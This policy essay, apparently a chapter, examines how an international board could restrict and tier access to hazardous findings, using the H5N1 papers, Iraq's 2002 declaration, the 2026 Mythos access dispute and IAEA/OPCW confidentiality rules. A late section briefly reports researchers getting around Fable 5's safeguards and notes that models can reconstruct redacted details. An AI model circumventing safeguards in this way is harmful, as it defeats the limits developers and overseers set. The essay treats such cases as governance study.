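The WHO called a meeting for 16 and 17 February and published the names of the 22 people it had invited. Avian Flu Diary (2012) reproduces the list, which breaks down roughly like this:

| Role | People |
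|---|---|
| Lead authors, and the head of Fouchier's institute | 3 |
| Head of the NIH institute that funded the research | 1 |
| Editors from *Science* and *Nature* | 2 |
| Acting chair of the US biosecurity board | 1 |
| Heads or staff of flu laboratories that work with the WHO | 7 |
| Officials and scientists from national health ministries and institutes | 6 |
| An ethicist and the head of a French research evaluation agency | 2 |

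The six people in the first three rows had a direct stake in what happened to the papers, and many of the others worked in laboratories that might use the results. Nobody on the list came from an intelligence or law enforcement agency. Fouchier told AFP that "this was a group of experts on influenza research" and that the broader scientific community should have a say.

The WHO had some excuse, because it wanted quick, practical answers about these two papers and planned later meetings, with a wider range of people, on the overall risks and benefits of such research. The meeting also represented the countries at risk much better than the US board did. Three participants came from Indonesia and one each from Vietnam, mainland China and Hong Kong, whereas all the board's voting members worked in the United States. But nobody came from Egypt or Bangladesh, where the virus was also circulating.

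Under tight security, the participants read the full and redacted versions of both papers. They then considered how a need-to-know channel might work: what someone would have to show to get the details, which organisation would decide, how it would send them out safely, and whether the recipients could keep them secret. They found no answers that anyone could put into practice quickly, and agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these papers.

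Neither team had used new methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out the redacted details. The people who needed those details were scattered across many countries, and national and international laws made it hard to set up a channel for sharing them. The participants also thought public health needs were too urgent to wait for one.

The argument about urgency is the least convincing, because the participants also wanted publication to wait for a review of the research's safety and a campaign to explain it to the public. Butler (2012), in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, expected this delay to last a few months. Laboratories could have had the details in the meantime if a channel for sharing them had existed. The argument about known methods is stronger, because the participants had both versions of the papers. Many flu researchers had also seen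 the papers already. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought nobody should have done the experiments, saw little to gain from restricting the papers at that stage.

### The board votes again

The US government called its board back on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. Members read them for two hours, questioned the authors and heard a classified security briefing. They learned that the new viruses weren't necessarily lethal to the ferrets, which hadn't been clear to everyone in the autumn.

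Francis Collins, the director of NIH, also told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up the promised channel quickly. In practice, the board could now only recommend publishing a paper in full or not at all.

NSABB unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the disagreement over Fouchier's paper. The majority thought nobody could use the revised paper to cause harm in the near term, because the mutations in it didn't seem to make a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority thought the mutations did make such a virus. The majority also expected the results to help laboratories watch for dangerous strains. The minority replied that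 wild viruses might evolve differently, so laboratories could end up looking for the wrong changes, and that existing surveillance was too weak to catch a dangerous strain before it spread.

The majority also had a reason that had little to do with the science. They feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information and would cooperate less on flu. An international board would have faced less of this suspicion, so it might have been freer to recommend secrecy.

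Both sides agreed that the government urgently needed a controlled way to share sensitive findings. The board expected more such findings "in the very near future". It also said that Fouchier should not add any information that would help someone build a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne. So the board still wanted to keep some knowledge from the public, but had no way to get it to the people who might need it.

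Kenneth Berns, a geneticist on the board, told Holtcamp that redaction had failed because it lacked a good international mechanism and "no agency was willing to take it on". The department accepted the board's new advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Osterholm's letter

Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, thought NIH had arranged the March meeting to get the result it wanted. His 12 April letter to the agency soon leaked. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes it in detail, though Osterholm's research centre publishes CIDRAP News.

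He complained that the experts who told the board how hard it would be to repeat the experiments did similar research themselves, so they had a stake in the decision. The board heard from nobody who tracked the virus in the field. He called the security briefing one of the most "useless" he had ever attended, partly because it didn't consider careless scientists who might repeat the work in unsafe laboratories. He thought officials had been looking for a way out of their dilemma and had put off the hard questions until the next paper, though he did not accuse anyone of a sinister motive.

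Amy Patterson, the NIH official who directed the board's work, replied that there had been "no 'right answer'" NIH wanted to steer it towards, according to CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that she also said officials from the WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had spoken for surveillance, many members had found the security briefing thorough, and Osterholm had sent no comments on the draft agenda. Osterholm said he had recommended other experts, but Patterson said NIH had received no such suggestions.

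Patterson had good answers to some of these complaints, but not to NIH's conflict of interest. NIH had funded the research, drawn up the agenda and told the board that redaction was impractical. Many board members also depended on NIH for research grants. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favoured publishing both papers, admitted that the risk of offending a funder had crossed his mind, though he said he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had paid for the research, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

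All 18 voters heard about the obstacles to redaction from NIH, the agency that would have had to overcome them. This could have distorted the vote even if NIH acted in good faith.

Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, later proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission that would have its own staff, budget and agenda (*H5N1*, Ehrlich, 2014). An agency that had funded the research under review would take only a limited part in the discussion. She also thought secrecy had damaged the board's credibility, because members had sworn confidentiality and couldn't correct false reports about their work. An AI board would face the same problem, and could reduce it by letting a spokesperson correct errors without revealing the finding.

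### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier worked in Rotterdam, so the American decision didn't settle what he could do. Van der Bruggen writes in *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015) that the American debate surprised the Dutch government, which saw export controls as its only tool. On 7 March 2012, the health minister told parliament that Fouchier would need a permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012).

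The Dutch government used rules about exporting weapons technology to require Fouchier to get a licence before publishing. Fouchier argued that basic science was exempt, called the demand censorship and considered publishing without a licence. He could have faced up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. The government held its own international meeting about the research and said it would decide for itself, whatever the American board advised. Fouchier applied under protest on 24 April and received the licence before the end of the month.

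Erasmus then went to court to challenge the principle of requiring a licence. A lower court sided with the government in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court annulled that ruling because Erasmus already had its licence and therefore had no case. Van der Bruggen found that the legal basis for requiring licences was still unclear in August 2015, more than three years after the dispute began.

The dispute also shows why a need-to-know channel was hard to build. A law that could stop Fouchier from publishing could also stop him from privately sending the details to a health laboratory in Jakarta. He might have needed a licence for each recipient outside the EU, while the Americans dealt with their own export rules.

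### The channel that never arrived

The channel seems never to have been built. In April 2012 Patterson said work on it was continuing. By November, NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) said no mechanism existed for sharing such findings on a need-to-know basis. The board left the design of one to further discussion among governments, publishers, scientists and the public.

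It did suggest how to recognise a bird flu finding that might need restriction:

1. It produces a virus that could do substantial harm to people or animals.
2. The harm could come soon.
3. Countermeasures are missing or inadequate.
4. Someone could misuse the finding with little extra information and easily available skills and materials.

A finding doesn't have to meet all four conditions if one of them is serious enough. The invented water-plant method would probably meet all four if "a virus" were changed to "an attack". It is less clear whether the encryption weaknesses of December 2026 would, because newer encryption standards already provide a countermeasure. The conditions would help an AI board decide what to restrict, but not who should receive the restricted details, which the meeting in Geneva had failed to settle.

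The obstacles remained six years later. In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2018) explain that a 1985 US directive allows basic research only to be published openly or classified. Redaction is possible only if the government invokes export controls. They knew of no international equivalent of the American board, and said that journals often had to make these decisions alone.

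One such case came in 2013, when the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* received a paper about a new botulinum toxin that existing antidotes didn't seem to stop. The journal published it without the toxin's genetic sequence, which it promised to keep confidential until there was an antidote. Without the sequence, other researchers couldn't check the result or start on an antidote. Later work found that existing antidotes did stop the toxin. Withholding the sequence was reasonable given what the journal knew, but it delayed this discovery. A working channel for sharing the sequence with a few independent laboratories might have let them find this out sooner.

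### Would an AI board fail in the same way?

An AI board could avoid the worst mistake of 2011 by setting up a channel for sharing restricted details before it needed one. The US government promised such a channel, then tried to design it while two journals waited. An AI board could decide in advance who qualifies for access, who checks them and how to send them the details. It could also practise on an invented finding to find legal problems like the Dutch licence before a real case. No international channel of this kind is known to exist for AI, so a board that received a finding tomorrow would be in roughly the same position as the WHO meeting.

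Known methods may be an even bigger problem for AI, because many attacks on AI models combine published techniques. An AI model can also help fill in what a redacted paper leaves out, much as one helped Chainguard find the PHP flaw from a hint. Redaction is more likely to work for the encryption weaknesses, since the discovery was new and the companies kept their methods private. Fouchier had presented his results at a conference in Malta before the board saw his paper.

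Many countries would urgently need warnings about AI findings, as they did with bird flu, but defenders wouldn't always need the dangerous part. Flu laboratories wanted the list of mutations so they could look for them, but the board wanted to remove that list. Water companies could work from a redacted warning, so in that case a board would need a secure channel only for the developers.

The objection to a national board applies just as strongly to AI. Keim, the American board's acting chair, said the United States had not meant to dominate a global issue, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. But Indonesia's poultry farmers had suffered heavy losses from the virus, and its officials saw redaction as the United States withholding information. European governments had a similar complaint about encryption in December 2026. An international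 board would give such countries a say, but its members' export laws would still apply to the details it sent out. Unless the founding treaty dealt with those laws, a laboratory could get the board's approval to share a finding and still need a licence from its own government.

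## Dividing information among states by tier

Even if export laws allowed a board to send a finding to any member, the board would still have to decide how much of it each state should get. The people who met in Geneva in 2012 had two versions of each bird flu paper, one with the dangerous details and one without. A board could prepare more than two versions, because a hazardous finding contains several kinds of information and few recipients need all of them.

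### Matching content to recipients

Most findings would divide into four levels of detail. For the invented water-plant method, they might look like this:

| Level | What a recipient would learn | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The board has restricted a finding about AI models and industrial equipment | Every member state |
| Threat | Which control systems are at risk, and how soon an attack is likely | Governments of countries that use those systems |
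| Defence | Which settings to change, and what an attack in progress looks like | Water companies and national cybersecurity agencies |
| Method | The prompts, the code and the cost | Developers who have to train models to resist the method, and a few laboratories that check the result |

Each level includes everything above it.

How much information a state needs depends on how exposed it is and what it can do in response. A country with many vulnerable control systems needs to know the defence, while the method is useful mainly in the few countries that develop capable open-weight models. How far the board can trust a state depends on whether its ministries can keep a secret and whether it has by treaty accepted the board's rules, such as a promise not to use findings for attacks.

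A simple rule would be to send each state as much detail as it needs, up to the level the board trusts it with. A country with vulnerable plants, good security and no AI developers would get the defence but not the method, which it could probably keep secret but has no use for. Limiting the method to states that can use it would also make a leak much less likely.

The rule works badly for a country that has the same plants but whose government networks are often hacked. That country needs the defence, but the board would trust it only with the notice, so it might learn the rest only when it is attacked. The board would owe such a country other help. It could ask the manufacturer to fix the equipment through an update without explaining why, or send engineers. Both cost more than sending a document, and the country would have to let foreigners change its water plants without being told the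 reason.

People can also work out a more restricted level from a less restricted one. An instruction to switch off a certain remote login shows an attacker where to look. Even a notice can be enough, as it was for Chainguard with the PHP flaw. So for each version, the board would have to estimate how long a skilled reader would take to reconstruct the method. If it would take two weeks, withholding the method gives defenders two weeks, which is long enough for software that updates itself but far too short for plants that have to order new equipment.

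States can also get the same version on different days. Giving developers a head start makes sense if everyone else would be waiting for their fix anyway. A head start is harder to justify when the recipients must decide together, because some will have had longer to read.

### What safety institutes could share

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers a similar problem for national AI safety institutes. The British and American institutes are closest to the leading companies, and Thurnherr asks what they should tell the rest of their international network. The network's founding members included Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China.

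Her test starts with information that seems worth sharing because it would build trust, add to other institutes' capacity or help the network agree on something. The institute then asks whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security, and whether the information is sensitive or proprietary. If both answers are no, it shares the information by default. If either is yes, it keeps the information from the network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. Unclear cases depend on domestic priorities. Thurnherr sorts the main kinds of information into three categories:

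| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| "No brainers", which the institutes should share | Lessons on running an institute, standards for testing and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray area", which they should decide case by case | Early research results, forecasts of AI capabilities, detailed testing methods, test results once the model is out |
| "High trust", which they should keep from the wider network | Test results before the model is out, access to unreleased models, model weights and other company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies |

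Test results can move from "high trust" to the "gray area" on the day a company releases the model. Until then, a leak could help the company's competitors or another country's laboratories. Once the model is out, there is less to protect, and other institutes may need to understand it.

The list protects companies' willingness to cooperate as well as national security. A company that voluntarily shows an institute its unreleased model may stop if the institute passes the results to a dozen governments. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that leading laboratories have preferred the UK institute to evaluate their models because it has no regulatory power. If so, agencies that can force a company to fix a problem may be the last to learn of it.

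The water-plant method would be hard to place. It is a technique for drawing out dangerous capabilities, and Thurnherr puts detailed testing methods, including such techniques, in the gray area. But she also says that a leak could help malicious actors draw out the same capabilities, which seems like a reason to put the method under "high trust". Part of the trouble is that her categories are broad, which she acknowledges, and she wants later work to split them. The four levels would be one way to do this. An institute could tell the whole network that a test for attacks on water plants exists and what it found, while keeping the prompts to itself.

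A board would need to make a more basic change to the framework, because the framework is about what serves the British and American institutes. It treats all network members except trusted allies as a single recipient, regardless of how exposed each one is. Warning a water company in Nairobi would matter only if doing so built trust, capacity or consensus. That is reasonable in advice to two national institutes, but an international board would also answer to Kenya.

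### Iraq's weapons declaration

The UN Security Council once had to divide a dangerous document among its members. In November 2002 it ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its missiles. On 7 December, Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages in Baghdad, some of which described its past attempts to build a nuclear weapon.

The fifteen Council members had agreed the day before that UN experts would screen the text before any government received it, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. The IAEA would screen the nuclear part, and UNMOVIC, the UN inspection commission led by Hans Blix, would screen the rest. The screening would have taken about ten days.

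The agreement lasted until Sunday night. American diplomats had spent the weekend pressing Alfonso Valdivieso, the Colombian ambassador who held the Council's presidency that month, to let them take the document. The presidency then announced that it would release the full text to members with the expertise to assess the risks of proliferation, according to Scoop's *UNSC decides to release Iraqi declaration to some* (2002). These turned out to be the five permanent members. *Security Council Members Fume as they Await Iraq Report* (Rizvi, 2002) reports that the United States sent copies to Britain and France on Monday and to Russia and China on Tuesday. The ten elected members had to wait for an edited version.

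US officials said they didn't want details of nuclear weapons production to reach countries that might be pursuing weapons programmes. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, denied that the permanent members were asserting a special privilege and said the Council was drawing on the expertise of declared nuclear powers.

This was a serious argument. The five permanent members are also the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, so they had little to learn from Iraq's failed programme, and the treaty forbids them to help anyone else get the bomb. The elected members included Syria, and officials in 2002 had good reason to worry about giving it notes on bomb-making. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared nuclear reactor.

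But the argument only justifies keeping the full text from the elected members. It doesn't justify the permanent members' refusal to wait for the edited version, as they had agreed to do on Friday. It also barely applies to the chapters on chemical and biological weapons and missiles, where being a declared nuclear power is irrelevant. And although the presidency gave expertise as the criterion, there is no sign that anyone checked whether Norway or Mexico had it.

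Syria's ambassador, Mikhail Wehbe, protested most loudly, telling reporters that the decision contradicted "every kind of logic the Security Council used to work on". Rizvi writes that Mexican and Norwegian diplomats were reportedly upset too, but made no public statements. According to Dawn, a Colombian diplomat admitted to a "political decision", and Secretary of State Colin Powell had called Colombian officials over the weekend. Rizvi notes that Powell also announced a large increase in military aid to Colombia at about that time, though neither report shows that the aid bought the decision.

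Iraq warned that the United States could distort the text, since Americans were making the copies. Distorting it would have been risky, because the inspectors also had the text. A board could avoid this accusation by having its own staff make every copy.

#### What the elected members received

RFE/RL (2002) reported that each elected member got an edited version of about 3,000 pages on 18 December. That is a quarter of the original, but the inspectors probably didn't judge the other 9,000 pages too dangerous to share. Eight days earlier, Blix had said his team was working through 3,000 pages of the declaration, so they may have left out most of the rest for other reasons. The IAEA's *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"* describes its own cuts as minimal. The agency removed information on weapons technology and on Iraq's attempts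 to develop weapons and sensitive nuclear material, along with anything that would serve as a "shopping list" of equipment or a guide to buying it.

Most of these cuts correspond to the method level. The guide to buying equipment is harder to classify, because naming a supplier helps the next buyer but also embarrasses the supplier and its government. When reporters asked Blix whether the inspectors would remove the names of foreign suppliers, he said it was subject to the Council's agreement. The permanent members would have had a say, and some of the suppliers could have been companies from their own countries. A board's rules should exclude embarrassment as a reason for cutting anything.

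The Council met on 19 December. In his *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq* (2002), Blix addressed some of his remarks to members who had received the text only a day earlier. His analysts had received it a week before those members but had spent that time preparing the edited version, so his assessment was provisional too. Thurnherr lists the time it takes to decide what to share among the drawbacks of sharing, and in this case the experts lost a week they could have spent studying the declaration.

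The United States had had more than a week to read the declaration. Negroponte told reporters that its omissions were another "material breach" of Iraq's obligations. UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* reports that Syria's Wehbe attended the meeting but took no part, because the elected members hadn't received the full text and so couldn't evaluate it. He also said that Iraq had cooperated fully, so Syria might well have rejected the American conclusion even if it had received all 12,000 pages. The Council put off further discussion until January so that everyone could finish reading, but the United States had already made its judgment public.

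Wehbe's objection was still strong, because the elected members had to judge whether Iraq had left anything out, and that is very hard to do with a text from which someone else has already removed pages. The edited version would probably have been enough if they had only needed to protect themselves against Iraqi weapons. Tiers suit recipients who have to act on a finding much better than board members who have to judge it. A board that doesn't trust some of its members with the method would do better to let them read it under supervision than to ask them to vote on an edited copy.

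### Who could use Claude Mythos in 2026

The disputes of 2026 were mostly about access to AI models. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that finds and exploits security flaws better than most human experts. The company didn't release it to the public, but let a group of organisations use it for defence only, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* puts the original group at more than forty, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. The group later grew to roughly 200, including the US government, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

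At first, the tiers mostly reflected who could act on the information. Mythos had found thousands of flaws, and often only the company that makes a product can repair it. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, people in Portugal get the fix too, even if nobody in Portugal has seen the model. But Portuguese companies also run their own software, which Microsoft won't check.

European politicians wanted more direct access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, asking that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, get access to the model. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a public hearing, citing short notice, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May. That weekend the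 company told the Commission that it would let ENISA into Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

#### The American order

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same model with more restrictions, built for general use. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that officials acted after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic argued that the workaround unlocked only one narrow ability and didn't justify such a broad response.

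The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company couldn't quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Some early users, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to an older preview version of Mythos, according to Constantin.

Nationality was a poor way to divide recipients. The order put Japan and India in the same tier as China and Russia, regardless of their security or how exposed their systems were. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", even though Britain's AI Security Institute had been one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos.

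The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of the order's two legal grounds was the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using this ground to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That seems right, since the order also cut off American customers, but ENISA couldn't use the model regardless of the motive.

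On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted the organisations on a list attached to a second letter. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption covered their foreign employees, so an Indian engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 while India's cybersecurity agency could not. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

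OpenAI announced a similar arrangement for its GPT-5.6 models on the same day. At the government's request, it released the models first to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who the partners were.

Lutnick withdrew all the June controls on 30 June. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The government could restore the restrictions if the company did not meet these commitments or circumstances changed. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed adding partners abroad. Foreign agencies no longer needed an exemption from the order, but they still had to be granted access.

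#### When ENISA got access

News reports conflict on when ENISA could first use Mythos. On 7 July, Bertuzzi wrote that the agency had already gained restricted access. In late June, The Next Web had listed ENISA among the organisations that the American order cut off. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, likewise says that the EU lost access within days of the offer.

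Reports that cite ENISA itself suggest the opposite. In early June, an ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access, and the EU still had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. In Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, an ENISA source said that even future access had "not yet been confirmed". On 10 September, a Commission spokesman said that ENISA had received access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

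Most likely, ENISA had only been offered access when the American order arrived, and reports that it lost access counted the offer as access. Working access probably began in late August or early September, but nobody has published the exact date.

On that reading, about a hundred days passed between the offer and the first confirmed tests, and the American order was in force for only 18 of them. Negotiations took up much of the rest, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports months of wrangling over the nature and scope of the access. The US government may have caused more than 18 days of the delay, because Anthropic was still coordinating with it about foreign partners after the order ended. But some of the delay would probably have happened anyway, since ENISA had no secure arrangement ready when the offer came.

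ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra much faster, within about a week of the model's release on 3 September. Since 2 August, the Commission had been able to demand access to such models under the EU's AI Act. That power may have encouraged both companies to grant access, but the Commission hasn't said whether it did. ENISA may also have learned how to handle a model like Astra from the months of work on Mythos.

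ENISA's place in the top tier also didn't guarantee it the newest model. It got Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1, and an insider told Techzine that the British institute hadn't received 5.1 either. A state can formally keep its tier and still fall behind if the holder gives it old versions. By December, European governments were complaining about access to the encryption findings as well as to models.

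### Who set the tiers, and how

On 7 July the European Commission proposed a more orderly system. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that companies with restricted models often don't make clear how they choose who gets access. By the end of 2026, the Commission and ENISA plan to write a "Blueprint" with criteria for different kinds of European recipients: EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers. The Blueprint would also set security conditions and set out what the EU should do if a company or a foreign government withdraws access.

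The Blueprint would make applicants easier to compare, but companies could ignore it because it would be non-binding guidance. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* points out that the whole plan has no legal force.

The systems differ in who chose the recipients, what they said they were looking for, and what someone left out could do:

| System | Who set the tiers | Criterion | What someone left out could do |
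|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's declaration, 2002 | The Council's president, under American pressure | Expertise in proliferation risks | Protest to the Council |
| Project Glasswing, from April 2026 | Anthropic | Unclear to the Commission and other outsiders | Lobby the company |
| US order of 12 June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Nationality | Lobby Washington, or sue in a US court |
| US letter of 26 June 2026 | US Commerce Department | A place on the department's list | Ask to join the list |
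| European Blueprint, due by the end of 2026 | The Commission and ENISA | Type of organisation, and security | Point to the criteria, which bind no company |

Nationality is the clearest criterion in the table but the worst match for need or trust. Glasswing's choices made more sense but were much harder for outsiders to check. A board would need criteria that outsiders can check and that match need and trust, and it could write them. Criteria based on types of equipment and recipient reveal nothing about any particular finding, so the board could publish them before it had any findings to keep secret. A government that read "Any member that uses the affected equipment gets the defence, if it meets these security conditions" would already know more than the elected members of the Security Council did in 2002.

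None of these systems had an appeal that worked in time. When a reporter asked Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, whether it was democratic to favour the five permanent members, he replied that the Council was master of its own deliberations. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The argument was decent, because remote use of software had long not counted as an export under the department's own published advice. But the government withdrew the order after 18 days, which probably left the court little to decide, as in the Dutch case over Fouchier's licence. ENISA would have been in a weaker position than the customer because it had lost only an offer.

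An appeal about access to a hazardous finding would have to take days, not months, which is usually possible because the question is narrow. For example, a government that wants the defence for its water plants has to show that it has the equipment and can keep a secret, and it can do both without seeing the finding.

None of these decisions involved a neutral party, either. In 2002 the United States wanted the declaration quickly for its own case against Iraq. In 2026 it was deciding which countries could use a model that, as Chatham House notes, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use in operations against adversaries. The United States may therefore have stood to gain from keeping the model from others, even if it acted for other reasons in June. At the G7 summit that month, governments discussed access for "trusted partners", which would widen the top tier but leave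 most of the world outside it.

### Access to a model and access to a finding

The fight over Mythos is only a partial guide to how a board would divide findings, because a company can take back access to a model, but a state would keep any findings it had read. Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 for all its users in about a day, but it could not have taken back what the members of Glasswing had already read about flaws. A list that the authorities can change "at any time" gives them real control over a model that runs on the developer's servers. Removing a state from a board's list would not undo what the state had learned, so the board would have to be more careful about whom it admits and could not rely on expulsion as a punishment.

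A company can also watch how people use its model, so Anthropic can promise to report malicious activity. But once a government has the water-plant method, nobody can see whether its officials are using it to protect their own plants or to study someone else's.

In other ways a model is more dangerous to share than a single finding. A finding about water plants is mainly useful against water plants, while a model like Mythos can keep producing new findings about whatever target its user chooses. This is a large part of its value to defenders. ENISA could use it to look for flaws that no board had heard of, in software that no American company would think to check. But someone with bad intentions could do the same, so the danger is much harder to predict.

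Fable 5 was in effect a redacted version of Mythos 5, and the Amazon researchers did roughly what a clever student might do in working out what was cut from a redacted paper. Lutnick lifted the controls once he was satisfied that the company had dealt with the risks, although Axios found it unclear how the company had done so. A developer can add safeguards to a model that is already in use, but a board can't improve the redaction in copies of a paper it has already sent out if someone works out what was cut.

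Access to models also affects access to findings, because a capable model can help a state work out what its version of a finding leaves out. The Commission expects open models to keep catching up with the most advanced ones. If a model could reconstruct a finding from a hint, a board's tiers would restrict access to that finding only until a good enough model was available to everyone.

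## Keeping secrets inside an international organisation

If a board withholds part of a finding from some members, somebody else has to hold the full version. At the IAEA and the OPCW, the secretariat has this role. Its permanent staff work for the organisation rather than for a government, and they hold information that most member states never see.

### What the IAEA's Board sees

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons sign an agreement that lets IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. Paragraph 5 of the IAEA's standard text for these agreements, INFCIRC/153, forbids the agency to pass what it learns "to any State, organization or person", with two exceptions. The agency may give specific information to the Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, but only as far as the agency's work requires. It may publish summaries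 about nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

An inspector at an enrichment plant might therefore see the layout and take measurements, and colleagues in Vienna would get the data they need to analyse. The 35 governments on the Board get a report from the Director General. The clause allows the Director General to tell them more, but doesn't entitle them to the inspectors' files.

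If a state considers a design especially sensitive, it can ask the agency to examine it on the state's own premises instead of sending it to Vienna. The design must stay available there for further examination. The state can also object to individual inspectors, though the Director General can refer repeated refusals to the Board.

The Board can act against a state without knowing its secrets, because it only has to find that the agency can't verify that the state didn't divert material to a weapon. For example, inspectors can report that guards kept them out of a building without revealing anything about the equipment inside.

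The Board must give the accused state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. Most disputes about the agreement can go to three arbitrators, but disputes about this kind of finding can't, so a state that thinks the Board relied on bad evidence has to persuade the same Board.

People who haven't seen the evidence thus make the most serious judgment. Iran once argued that it couldn't be in non-compliance because the inspectors had never reached that conclusion. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* rejects the argument because the report to the Board doesn't have to contain the word "non-compliance". Leaving the judgment to the Board is reasonable if the Board understands how the staff reach their conclusions. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, complained that specialists had spent a decade changing the safeguards system without explaining the changes to member states.

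### The OPCW's classification system

OPCW inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites, so companies worry about competitors as much as governments worry about spies. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a whole annex on confidentiality, and the policy that the OPCW (2017) revised to implement it sorts confidential information into three levels:

| Level | Harm from a leak | Typical contents |
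|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to the treaty, a state, a company or a person | General reports on inspections, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly protected | Serious damage, including to national security | Samples and their analysis, site plans, customer lists |

In 2024 the OPCW secretariat added a marking, "OPCW Official", for everything unclassified, according to the *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024).

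A document's classification level doesn't determine who may read it. Members need one another's annual declarations to check compliance, so the secretariat has to provide them even if the declaring state has marked them highly protected. A less sensitive document might go only to the few employees who work on it. An AI board should likewise decide who may read a document separately from how sensitive it is, since a highly sensitive list of vulnerable equipment might still have to go to many governments.

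The state that supplies information chooses its classification level, and the Director-General chooses the level for material that the staff produce. States may not use a marking to conceal a violation. If laboratories classified their own findings, an AI board would need a similar safeguard to stop them from marking a finding highly protected just because it was embarrassing.

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* restricts access inside the secretariat "strictly on a need-to-know basis". Each job description specifies what confidential information the employee may see. Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them until five years after they leave. Where possible, they store files about a plant in a form that doesn't identify it, and they can leave some documents locked up at the plant. A state gets at least thirty days' notice before an employee is cleared to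 see confidential information about it. An AI board couldn't wait thirty days to read an urgent finding, so it would have to clear its staff in advance.

#### Investigating a leak

The Director-General must promptly investigate if there is sufficient indication of a breach, or if any member state alleges one. People directly involved get the full report, and any member state can ask for a version without the confidential details. If the investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should explain the delay.

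OPCW employees who leak confidential information can face discipline, and in serious cases the Director-General can waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. Former employees can lose financial entitlements. The OPCW isn't liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that loses a trade secret this way can't recover its losses from the organisation.

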